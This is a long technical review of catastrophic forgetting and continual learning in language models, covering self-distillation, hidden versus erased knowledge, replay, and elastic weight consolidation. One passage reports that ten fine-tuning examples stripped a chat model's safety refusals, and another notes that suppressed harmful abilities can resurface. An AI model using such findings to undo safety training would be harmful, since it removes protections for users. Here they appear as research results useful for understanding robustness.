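RL needs a way to score answers, but many tasks come with good examples and no automatic check. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) proposes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains a model on its own answers without a reward. The same model serves as both teacher and student.

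The teacher receives a question and an expert's example answer, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer. At each token, the training program compares the student's next-token probabilities with those the teacher would give at the same point, and adjusts the student to reduce KL(student ‖ teacher). The program also slowly moves the teacher's weights toward the student's. The data are on-policy because the student writes the answers, and the example guides the training without requiring the student to copy its exact words. The researchers report that models can learn new skills this way while keeping their earlier abilities.

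Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that, in their mixture model, the SDFT student and teacher both converge to the behaviour that the example encourages if they start close enough to it and the example keeps influencing the teacher. The student then keeps as much of the old behaviour as the teacher does when the example is in its context. If the example makes the teacher stop using tables, the student will learn to stop using them too.

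*Denser ≠ Better* tested a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), whose teacher sees extra information such as feedback or a correct solution. The researchers trained models with either SDPO or GRPO on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

SDPO learned the first two tasks better than GRPO, reaching 56.4% in maths and 65.7% in science, compared with 44.7% and 56.4%. By the end of the sequence, however, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%, little better than the 32.7% it started from, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, far below the original 48.9%. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. The teacher's weights stayed fixed in this version of SDPO. When they instead moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, the model collapsed after the third task, with scores near zero.

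GRPO scores a whole answer, whereas SDPO gives the student a target for every token. A teacher that has seen a particular solution may favour its wording and layout, and the student learns these along with the content. *Denser ≠ Better* proves that SDPO's target is at least as far from the old policy, in KL(new ‖ old), as the closest policy with the same success rate. The target is strictly further away whenever the teacher's preferences differ from the closest policy's on answers the target policy would give. In the earlier example, a teacher that had seen the long reply would push the assistant towards long replies, even though short ones were equally good.

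The teacher's stability also matters. When the researchers moved the teacher 40% of the way to the student every ten steps and held it fixed in between, the average score on five benchmarks after maths training was 71.8%, compared with 65.3% when they moved it 5% of the way at every step. Both teachers follow the student at about the same overall rate, but the first gives a steadier target.

Training the student on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers helped with tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed format, but hurt in maths and science, where long reasoning often contains needless checks and mistakes.

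After training on a single subject, performance tended to fall most on benchmarks that were moderately similar to the training data. For example, accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 62.9% to between 55.9% and 61.6% after SDPO, depending on which of the four subjects was used for training, but stayed above 62% after GRPO. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in large linear models, where moderately similar tasks interfere most, but neither finding proves what causes the losses in a language model.

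These experiments don't test SDFT, but both methods rely on a teacher with extra information, so SDFT could also teach a student preferences that the new task doesn't require. A model that trains on its own answers can still drift if the training target shifts it toward different ones.

### When the advantage holds

RL has the clearest advantage over imitation when the examples come from a system that answers very differently from the model being trained, as is usual when a company buys or generates training data from a stronger model. The advantage should shrink if engineers sample several correct answers and train on the ones the current model is already likely to give. A model's own answers may go out of date as training proceeds, which might explain the 14-point loss that Chen and colleagues saw in a model trained on its own earlier answers.

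A harder new task also requires a larger change to the policy, even if the training method always finds the closest solution. If the old policy succeeds with probability z, the closest policy that is always right has a KL(new ‖ old) of −ln z. This is 0.7 nats for a task the model already gets right half the time and 3.0 nats for one it gets right one time in twenty. The larger change needed on harder tasks may help explain why RL caused more forgetting on MRCL, where starting scores were low, than in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. MRCL also trained each model on five tasks in a row instead of one, which gave forgetting more time to build up.

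RL may fail to teach a model an answer that it rarely produces. If the model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of groups of 64 answers will contain it, and the other groups give GRPO nothing to reinforce. The company's new leave rule could be such a case, because an assistant that has learned "25 days" may almost never answer "30 days" by chance. The engineers would then have to supply the new fact through examples or a teacher model that is given the rule. They could still reduce the risk to other behaviour by keeping the rest of each training answer close to what the assistant would have written.

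## Is forgotten behaviour erased or only harder to reach?

When an update makes a model worse at an old task, the weights may have lost what the task requires, or they may still contain it but the usual request no longer brings it out. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to psychologists who separated the information people store from the information they can recall. Both kinds of loss look the same on an ordinary test, but other tests should distinguish them.

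| Test | If training erased the behaviour | If training only blocked access |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | The behaviour stays lost | It may return |
| Retrain briefly | Relearning is no faster than in a similar model that never had the behaviour | Relearning is faster |
| Examine the activations | They reveal no more about the old task than those of a model that never learned it | They reveal more |

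### Changing the request

Rewording the prompt is the simplest test because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reworded prompts to look unlike the fine-tuning data, and models recovered abilities they seemed to have lost. As Harmon and colleagues summarise the argument, a model has to infer its task from the prompt, and fine-tuning skews that inference without erasing the ability.

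When Harmon and colleagues read their models' answers by hand, they found examples of the formatting problem mentioned earlier. A model trained further on code might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then continue into code, often with answers embedded in it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem. Examples of other questions can teach a model how to format an answer, but not who was president, so some of the answers counted as forgotten were probably still in the weights.

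If rewording the prompt brings back a forgotten behaviour, the ability must have survived in some form. Failure is inconclusive, because the ability may be gone or nobody may have found the right wording yet.

### Retraining on half of the old task

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call a loss of performance "spurious forgetting" if the underlying knowledge survives. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, they argue that many sharp drops in performance come from a loss of task alignment, which is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

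To test this, they trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people, and finally about 20,000 new ones. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout the last stage, retrained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that other half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and still 96% for the final one. The facts were arbitrary, so practising one person's birthday could not have taught the model another's. Comparing the 96% with the 10% understates the recovery, because the 10% counts only the first token of each answer and the 96% requires the whole answer to match.

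This is strong evidence that the facts survived, but the experiment was designed to separate facts from the skill of answering questions, and the two are harder to separate in the company assistant. Retraining on half of the old questions also takes a lot of data.

Zheng and colleagues report that Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion weights, recovered with much less training. Ten training examples that gave it an obedient identity cut its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals the original model had written, brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple response, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that never had any safety training. Without a comparison with such a model, the result doesn't show that the old refusals were still stored.

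### Facts that return without practice

Old facts can come back while a model trains only on new ones. Palit and colleagues trained a small language model on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B, and then on facts about 500 new people. Answers about group A came from one half of the possible answers, while answers about group B and the new people came from the other half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the new training data contained nothing about group A, and later declined slowly.

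To see how a fact can disappear and return, suppose the model scores possible home cities for someone from Boston. It gives Boston 5, Chicago 3 and Madrid 2, and picks the highest. If everyone in the new training data comes from Europe, the quickest way to reduce the error is to raise the scores of all European cities for everybody. Adding 4 to Madrid's score makes it 6, so the model now wrongly picks Madrid. But Boston still beats Chicago by 2, and removing the added 4 restores the right answer.

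Palit and colleagues made the same kind of correction by subtracting the average change in the scores for group A's facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which was caused by changes that differed from one fact to the next. No single correction can reverse those changes, so the slow decline is closer to true erasure.

The researchers explain the unaided recovery with a simplified model. Language models contain normalisation layers, which keep the size of the internal signal fixed, so a large shift shared by all facts leaves less of the signal for the details of each one. Once the language model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with those too, so training reduces it.

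They also tested OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion weights, on 422 facts. When they taught it random facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts fell, recovered, and then gradually declined. When they taught it which companies made certain real products, its recall of the old facts never recovered. The shared shift remained useful in this case because a product's type gives a clue to its maker.

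Removing the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts, but when compared at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one. Most of the facts that seemed permanently lost after the product training were therefore still in the weights.

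### Why fast relearning proves less than it seems

Hermann Ebbinghaus observed in the nineteenth century that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists call savings. Fast relearning in a network doesn't prove that it kept the old skill, because a network can also learn quickly when its weights are a good starting point for learning.

Two networks can give the same wrong answer, yet one can improve far more than the other in a single training step. Suppose a network has two weights in a chain, a and b, and its answer to a certain input is a · b. The target is 1 and b is 0, so the answer is 0 whatever the value of a. One training step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises b by 0.1a, and the answer becomes 0.1a². That is 0.1 if a = 1, but only 0.001 if a = 0.1, a hundredfold difference. The larger a may be left over from the forgotten skill, or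 it may come from another task that uses the same weight.

To separate these explanations, researchers can teach the skill to a model that never had it but had otherwise similar training. Zhou (2026) did this in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and invented facts, such as that the element of a place called Myrorak is zoridium. For each fact, one copy of the model learned the correct element, a second saw both names just as often but never learned that they belonged together, and a third learned the wrong element. All three then trained on the same stream of other facts before being taught the correct one.

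The copy that had known the fact relearned it faster than the second copy in all three repetitions. The third copy had no clear advantage over the second, so practice with the question alone does not seem to explain the result. The saving was about 0.7 of an update, or roughly 18% of the just under four updates needed to learn a fact the model had never seen.

However, the forgetting was incomplete, because just before relearning, the first copy's odds of giving the right answer were still about 1.5 times those of the second. Zhou adjusted for this difference and still found an advantage, but could not test facts that the model had forgotten completely, because trying to make the model forget more ruined it. The experiment is evidence that a modest trace of the old fact remains.

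In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied a more complete loss. They trained speech-recognition models on one language and then switched them to another, to imitate children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers shuffled the audio and the model had to guess from the text so far.

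Across the experiments, the models relearned their first language 14% faster than models that had never heard it learned it. They were also faster than models that had started with a related language, so the advantage didn't come only from early exposure to language in general. It came largely from the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Replacing those layers with ones from a model without the early exposure removed a significant part of the advantage. The models had kept some sound processing that helped them relearn German, but far less than the language itself.

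### Looking for old skills in the activations

Another test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a network whose weights stay fixed. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies probes to image classifiers after attempts to make them forget a category. Several classifiers no longer identified any image in the category correctly, but a probe could still pick those images out. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear correction to the activations restored most of an image classifier's accuracy on an old task. The remaining gap suggests that training had also done some real damage.

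A probe has the same weakness as relearning, because it learns from labelled examples of the old task. A network that never learned the category "cat" may still detect fur and pointed ears, and a probe could use those to find cats. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), Van de Ven and colleagues have warned that a successful probe doesn't straightforwardly show that knowledge of the task remains. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore uses a reference network retrained without the category.

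Evidence that forgotten behaviour survives is more convincing if the network itself still uses the old information. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules. In one set of runs that deleted half the rules, the share of deleted rules in the models' own output soon fell from about half to almost zero. Yet when the input contained deleted rules, the models still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next.

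That ability also faded, but only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate doubled the time until the model stopped producing the deleted rules, but quadrupled the time until it stopped understanding them. Luo, Lee and colleagues attribute the slower loss to random noise in the updates, which gradually moves the weights even after the visible behaviour has settled. They saw a similar gap between the two losses in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. Neither experiment required the model to learn anything new, so ordinary updates may damage old knowledge sooner.

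### When reinforcement learning brings an ability back

When developers follow SFT with RL, the second stage can restore abilities that the first weakened. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) trained models to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training. They also tested the models with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13, to see whether the models could apply their arithmetic to a changed rule.

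In an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), at checkpoint 140, then fell while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning (RL) recovered part of the loss, but only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200. Even then, accuracy generally did not exceed the early peak. Between those checkpoints, the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, which gave RL a useful mix of successes and failures to learn from.

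The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on reasoning and then used RL on maths problems. Its average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3% at its best SFT checkpoint to 51.1% at the end of SFT, and RL brought it back to 54.6%. But the average conceals very different results:

| Benchmark | Best SFT checkpoint (%) | End of SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
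| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 |

Truthfulness mostly returned. Maths problems are unlikely to have taught it, which suggests that SFT had made it harder to reach rather than erased it. Instruction following barely improved. MMLU-Pro rose above its earlier best, so RL must have added something as well as restoring what was lost. Jin and colleagues also found that RL without earlier SFT can worsen performance outside the training task. This supports their view that RL mainly revives existing abilities, but the models without SFT were also worse at the training task, so they aren't a clean control.

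### What this means for an operator

A fall in a benchmark score may overstate how much a model has lost. If the company assistant stops drawing tables, its engineers can first try wording the request differently. They can then retrain a copy on a few table requests and test it on kinds of table that the retraining left out. To find out whether the old skill survived, they would need to compare the copy with a similar model that never had the skill and was given the same retraining. They can repair the assistant without this comparison, as long as they know that the retraining works and what else it changes.

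A manager who asks for a table in the usual way and gets prose has lost the behaviour in practice, even if the model can still produce tables when prompted differently. A score on ordinary requests measures that loss correctly. Whether the behaviour is erased or only hidden affects how much work it takes to restore. That work may increase if the engineers wait, since further training can slowly erase what an earlier update only hid.

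It also matters for behaviour that a developer wanted to remove. If training has only suppressed a harmful ability, an unusual prompt or a small later update may bring it back, just as it can bring back the tables.

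## What does rehearsing old data buy?

The company's engineers could retrain the assistant after an update has made it worse at producing tables, but it is usually easier to include some requests for tables in the update's training data. This method, called replay, supplies the gradient of the old task's error, which sequential training lacks.

### How replay works

The engineers first need a store of old examples, such as past requests paired with good answers. If there are too many to keep, they can use reservoir sampling to choose which ones to store. The program gives each example a random number when it arrives and keeps the examples with the highest numbers, as many as will fit. Every past example then has the same chance of being in the store, however old it is.

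For each place in a training batch, the program draws an old example with probability p and a new one with probability 1 − p. On average, training then reduces

L_mix = (1 − p) · L_new + p · L_old.

In the two-weight model from earlier, the store needs only one example, the old input (1, 0) with its target of 1. The mixed gradient is

(1 − p)(w₁ + w₂) · (1, 1) + p(w₁ − 1) · (1, 0).

Its second component is zero only if w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the first component is then zero only if w₁ = 1. Training can therefore no longer stop at (0.5, −0.5). For any p between 0 and 1, it ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks.

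The share still affects how long this takes. With a learning rate of 0.1, the old answer after 100 steps is 0.93 if p is 50%, but only 0.52 if p is 1%. The new answer is nearly right in both cases, so engineers who stopped training as soon as the model had learned the new task would get little protection from a 1% share.

### A store of past experience for agents

Replay is more complicated for RL agents because an older policy chose the stored actions. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a method called CLEAR. At each step, CLEAR stores the agent's observation, its action, the reward, the probability its policy gave to each action and its estimate of future reward. If the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would take it with probability 0.25, that experience counts half as much in training.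 CLEAR also penalises KL(old ‖ new) and changes in the estimates of future reward, but only on stored experience.

The researchers trained agents on three first-person 3D games in a repeating cycle. The scores below are averages over all of training, so they include every drop after a task switch.

| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each game | 29.2 | 8.8 | 19.9 |
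| One network, no replay | 18.0 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| CLEAR, half replay | 31.4 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| CLEAR, half replay, no penalties | 28.7 | 7.8 | 16.6 |
| CLEAR, only replay | 31.1 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

Using replay for half of the training data removed most of the loss, and replay without the penalties did nearly as well. Training on replay alone slowed new learning, because each later game made up a smaller share of the stored data. When the researchers introduced a fourth game at different points, agents trained on half replay learned it equally well each time, while agents trained only on replay learned it less well the later it came.

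The store of old data can be fairly small. During 900 million frames of play, storing 5 million frames worked almost as well as storing 450 million. The agent forgot slightly more with the smaller store, perhaps because it overfitted to the few examples it kept seeing.

Storing personal data also creates legal duties. A store of the assistant's past conversations would contain employees' questions about pay and sick leave. In the European Union, people can in many circumstances require an organisation to erase their personal data. The engineers would then have to find and delete the copies in the store, and the model might still reproduce something it had learned from the deleted data.

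Stored examples can also become outdated. Suppose a tenth of the training examples about leave still give the old answer of 25 days and the rest give the new answer of 30. Training error is then lowest when the assistant answers "25 days" a tenth of the time. Rolnick and colleagues make a similar point about agents whose available actions change, and suggest that some settings may need methods that forget selectively. Somebody therefore has to check the stored examples whenever the rules change.

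### How much old text is enough?

For a language model, the old data can be a sample of its pretraining text. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much is needed. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of new data and a replay share of 0 to 5%. They stopped each run where the error on held-out new text was lowest. From 1,500 runs, they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts the rise in the model's error on pretraining text:

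rise = A · D^β / ((1 + B · p) · N)^α + E.

D is the number of distinct new tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the replay share. The researchers fitted the other five numbers separately for each kind of text. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. Because B is large (between 263 and 9,135), even a small p has a strong effect.

Bethune and colleagues claim in their abstract that a 1% share of pretraining data "prevents the model from forgetting the pretraining set", but the formula suggests that it only reduces forgetting. For the smallest model and 30 million tokens of scientific papers, the predicted rise in error is about 0.68 without replay and 0.22 with 1%. For the largest model, it is 0.11 without replay and 0.07 with 1%. Part of the remaining rise is the constant E, about 0.06 here. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to their learning rate,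 which was higher than at the end of pretraining and would have raised the error even with nothing new to learn. The benefit also depends on the new text. By the same formula, 1% replay halves the rise excluding E for Wikipedia articles and divides it by about 28 for maths problems.

This protection requires little old data. In one run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 old tokens by the time it reached its best result on the new text. Replay had little effect on that result and sometimes improved it. However, the old text must be varied enough. In a long run that repeated a small set of old tokens, the model overfitted to them and forgot more.

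Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found larger benefits for the new task. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. With the best replay share, these models matched models trained without replay on up to 1.87 times as much new data. In Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and Basque question answering by 2%. Replay seems to help most when the new material was rare in pretraining. It also takes extra computation. If the replay share is p, a run that keeps all its new data needs 1/(1 − p) times as many steps, so a 1% share adds about 1% to the run and a 50% share doubles it.

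If the budget is fixed, replay takes the place of new data. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained larger models on legal or German text and compared fixed replay shares of up to 32%. More replay reduced forgetting but limited how well the models learned the new text. For a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights trained on German, the general error rose by 0.419 without replay and by 0.019 with 32% replay, while the error on German text was slightly worse with replay, at 1.807 instead of 1.793. The 1% share from Bethune and colleagues is therefore not a safe default for every update, and their own formula predicts more forgetting as the amount of new data grows.

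### Choosing what to replay, and when

Replaying a fixed share of old data trains the model equally on skills that are fading and skills that are not. Thede and colleagues instead propose choosing examples during training. Their method scores each old example by how much the model's error on it has risen since the update began, and each new example by how far the model's error on it exceeds that of a model already specialised in the new text. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half of the candidates. At first these are all new examples, because the model has not yet forgotten anything, but the share of old examples rises to between 19% and 32% by the end.

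When a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model was trained on legal text, its general error rose by 0.071 with this method and by 0.125 with a fixed 10% share of old data, though it learned the legal text equally well both ways. In the Qwen3.5 model, the method produced slightly better German than 32% replay, but scores on general tests fell by 6.1 points instead of 3.9. The method also requires engineers to train the specialist model and score every candidate example, though a 4-billion-weight model could choose the examples for a 35-billion-weight one.

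*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when to replay old examples. It stores 2% of each task's examples and replays them at growing intervals, modelled on schedules people use to memorise material. It measures time by how far the weights have moved, and one "day" is the total movement in the first 24 steps of a task. Replay takes place after days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on. During replay, a penalty also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task.

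On a sequence of 15 language tasks, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights finished with an average score of 8.2 with no protection against forgetting, 34.7 with replay at fixed intervals and 42.1 with FOREVER, which combines replay at growing intervals with a penalty. Training on all the tasks together gave 48.2. Only part of FOREVER's advantage comes from its schedule. In a test on one task order, with the same amount of replay each time, growing intervals scored 42.5, equal intervals 40.9 and shrinking intervals 37.2. Removing only the penalty lowered the score to 39.9. Storing half of the old examples instead of 2% raised the full method's score from 42.5 to 46.4, a gain of 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 points from replacing equal intervals with growing ones.

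Early replay probably helps because forgetting is fastest at the start of a new task. Feng and colleagues found that the error on old tasks rose about seven times as fast in the first 60 steps as in steps 240 to 300. This fits the sharp drop in performance that De Lange and colleagues saw just after a change of task.

Replay can be useful even within a single task. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) addresses language models that lose the ability to solve some problems during one RL run, and proposes returning to problems the model had mastered.

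### Old data that the model writes itself

A language model can generate its own replay data. Earlier researchers trained a separate network to produce imitations of old examples, but a language model already generates text similar to what it learned from. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, save a frozen copy of the model before the update and sample text from it. They then train the new model to reduce

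L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay,

where λ sets the weight given to old behaviour. L_replay can be the ordinary next-token error on the sampled text, or the KL divergence from the frozen copy's next-token probabilities to the new model's. On text that the frozen copy wrote, the two push the weights in the same direction on average, but KL is less noisy because it uses the copy's full list of next-token probabilities, not just the token that was sampled.

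In a small test, a model with 2 million weights learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and a second kind of addition in turn. It lost each skill as it learned the next when it had no replay, but lost none when it replayed samples it had generated itself. In a model with 205 million weights trained further on maths text, a KL penalty on self-generated samples protected old behaviour about as well as one on the real pretraining data.

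The researchers also trained an instruction-following Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a text, the model wrote passages such as the title of a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and the start of a Python program. Applying the KL penalty to these samples almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. Applying it to another developer's pretraining data worked equally well. Ordinary next-token training on the other developer's data caused more forgetting than no replay at all, possibly because the model had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text.

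Self-generated replay removes the need to store old data, but some of the privacy problem remains because a model may reproduce personal details from its training data. Replay may also miss important behaviour. Text that a model writes without a request looks like web pages and code, and is unlikely to include many refusals of harmful requests. Marek and colleagues did not test refusals. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that rehearsal protects only what the stored or generated experience preserves. A 1% sample of pretraining text or a store of typical requests has the same limitation. If nobody thinks to include requests for tables, replay may do little to preserve how the model handles them.

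### When the model has no room left

No choice of replay data can help a model that cannot hold both the old and new material. The two-weight model reached this limit at the third task, because no pair of weights could solve all three. Marek and colleagues looked for the same limit in language models. They pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, using either 20 or about 17,000 tokens per weight, then trained them on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text.

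The lightly trained model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by losing some English. Changing λ only shifted the balance between the two languages. In related tests, small or heavily trained models with a strong penalty failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining error, larger ones forgot less.

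Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per weight, which would give the 6-million-weight model room for roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. They note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheaper to run. Such models could have little spare capacity before their first update. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and one new task. The researchers could not measure spare capacity directly, so they inferred it from model size and training error. The limit for a large commercial model is unknown.

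### A hard baseline to beat

Replay works well for such a simple method. In the *FOREVER* experiments, mixing in the stored 2% gave final averages of 65.8, 65.1 and 34.6 on three sets of tasks. The best results from three methods that stored no examples were 59.4, 54.1 and 32.9. CLEAR did much better on a sequence of Atari games than a method that slows changes to important weights, even though only that method was given the points where the game changed. Replay can also save training time. Marek and colleagues found that it allowed a high learning rate without the usual forgetting, so the model reached its target sooner despite the extra data.

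The main obstacle is often access to the old data. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that developers who release a model's weights almost never release its training data, and recommends using similar public text with a KL penalty. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original data with new text generated by the unmodified model, which was possible because NVIDIA had published the later-stage training data for its Nemotron 3 Super model. Substitutes are less reliable when they differ from what the model originally learned. Thede and colleagues had to use Nemotron's data to protect Qwen models, and their method's advantage over fixed shares was smaller on tests of Qwen's skills than on general text.

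If an agent's old environment no longer exists, the agent can't collect new experience there to replace data that its operator failed to store or had to delete. Rolnick and colleagues accept that methods that protect the weights may be more suitable when old data can't be stored.

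## Can old behaviour be held in place while the model learns?

A developer who can't retrain a model on old data can instead restrict how updates change it. She can penalise changes to its weights or outputs, remove the part of each training step that would damage old behaviour, or let only a small part of the network change. These methods keep a summary of the old behaviour instead of the old data, and many of their failures come from what the summary leaves out.

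### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that old behaviour depends on most. It can be derived from KL divergence. Let K(w) be the average KL(old ‖ new) on the old task's inputs when the new policy has weights w. The limit that Luo and colleagues proved means that a small K guarantees a small loss on the old task.

At the old weights, the two policies are identical, so K is zero. KL is never negative, so K is at its minimum there and its slope is zero too. For small changes, only the curvature matters:

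K(w) ≈ ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ · dᵢ · dⱼ,

where dᵢ is the change in weight i. F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry Fᵢⱼ is the average, over old inputs x and answers y drawn from the old policy, of the rate at which ln π(y | x) changes with weight i times the rate at which it changes with weight j. The diagonal entries, Fᵢᵢ, measure how strongly the outputs react to each weight alone. The others measure how the effects of two weights combine.

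For a model with a billion weights, the full matrix has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal and trains the model to reduce

L_new + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ · dᵢ²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reached the same formula through Bayes' rule. They compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value and is stiffer for important weights. The engineers need the old data once, to calculate the importances. After that they store two extra numbers per weight, its importance and its old value.

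### Where the diagonal falls short

In the earlier two-weight model, the old input is (1, 0), so the old answer depends only on w₁. EWC gives w₁ importance 1 and w₂ importance 0. Training on the new task ends at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. With a penalty of strength 1 applied equally to both weights, training ends at about (0.67, −0.33), where both answers are off by about 0.33.

EWC does worse if we swap the two inputs. Suppose the old task has input (1, 1) and target 1, which the model has learned with weights (0.5, 0.5), and the new task has input (1, 0) and target 0. All four entries of F are now 1, and the full penalty is (λ/2) · (d₁ + d₂)². This penalty stays at zero if w₁ falls and w₂ rises by the same amount, so training with it reaches weights (0, 1), which solve both tasks.

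The diagonal version penalises each change separately, (λ/2) · (d₁² + d₂²), so it doesn't push w₂ up. At λ = 1, training stops at (0.25, 0.5), and both answers are wrong by 0.25. Changing λ doesn't reduce the total error, because the new answer is wrong by 0.5λ/(1 + λ) and the old one by 0.5/(1 + λ), which always add up to 0.5.

### How well EWC works

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to read digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. With no penalty, the network quickly forgot the first task. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but stopped the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, it learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of experiment in a paper with the same title, and again found much less forgetting and slightly less efficient learning of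 new tasks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, returning to each game several times. An agent could earn up to one point per game, with a full point for playing at human level or better. Without EWC, its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned to play several games but scored lower than ten separate networks. The EWC agents also had a store of recent experience for each game and a few game-specific weights, so they didn't rely on the penalty alone.

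One test showed that EWC had treated some weights as unimportant when they mattered. The researchers added noise to a trained agent's weights, but only in ways that, according to EWC's importance scores, should not affect its play. This noise did as much harm as noise that followed the scores less strictly.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace much of EWC's poor performance to how it handles confident answers. In a classifier, the importance EWC assigns to the weights that feed the correct category is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network gives that category. If p rises from 0.7 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.09 to 0.0001, so EWC protects the old task less as the network learns it better.

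Part of this fall comes from a shortcut in the calculation. By definition, F averages over all the answers the old policy might give, including rare wrong ones. With two categories, this makes the factor p(1 − p), or about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The version that Liu and Chang analyse uses only the correct labels, which makes the factor a hundred times smaller there. But even the exact value is low, because a small change in the weights barely affects a confident answer. Later training may make large changes, whose effects F does not describe.

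To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the network's scores when calculating importance. A confident correct answer then produces a large gradient, as a confident mistake normally would. In one test, an image classifier learned 50 categories and then another 50 in ten steps. Its final accuracy was 5.8% with standard EWC and 58.9% with their version.

The revision worked less well on four tasks that combined images and text. After the last task, accuracy at judging statements about pairs of photographs fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with standard EWC, and from 72.8% to 66.5% with the revision. On the first task, answering questions about images, accuracy still fell from 67.7% to 33.6% with the revision.

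EWC can also protect behaviour that the developer wants to change. If the old data include questions about leave, the penalty helps preserve the answer "25 days" along with the tables. The engineers could exclude those questions when they calculate importance, but the penalty may still protect the same weights if other questions depend on them.

### Protecting the weights that moved most

Calculating each weight's importance in a large model takes extra gradient computations, and the exact version also needs answers from the old policy. Luo and colleagues avoid both with continual policy optimisation (CPO) by assuming that a task depends on the weights that changed most while the model learned it.

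After each task, CPO ranks the weights in each matrix by how much they changed and adds the top few per cent to a list of protected weights. During the next task, it penalises the model in proportion to the average absolute change in the protected weights since the last checkpoint.

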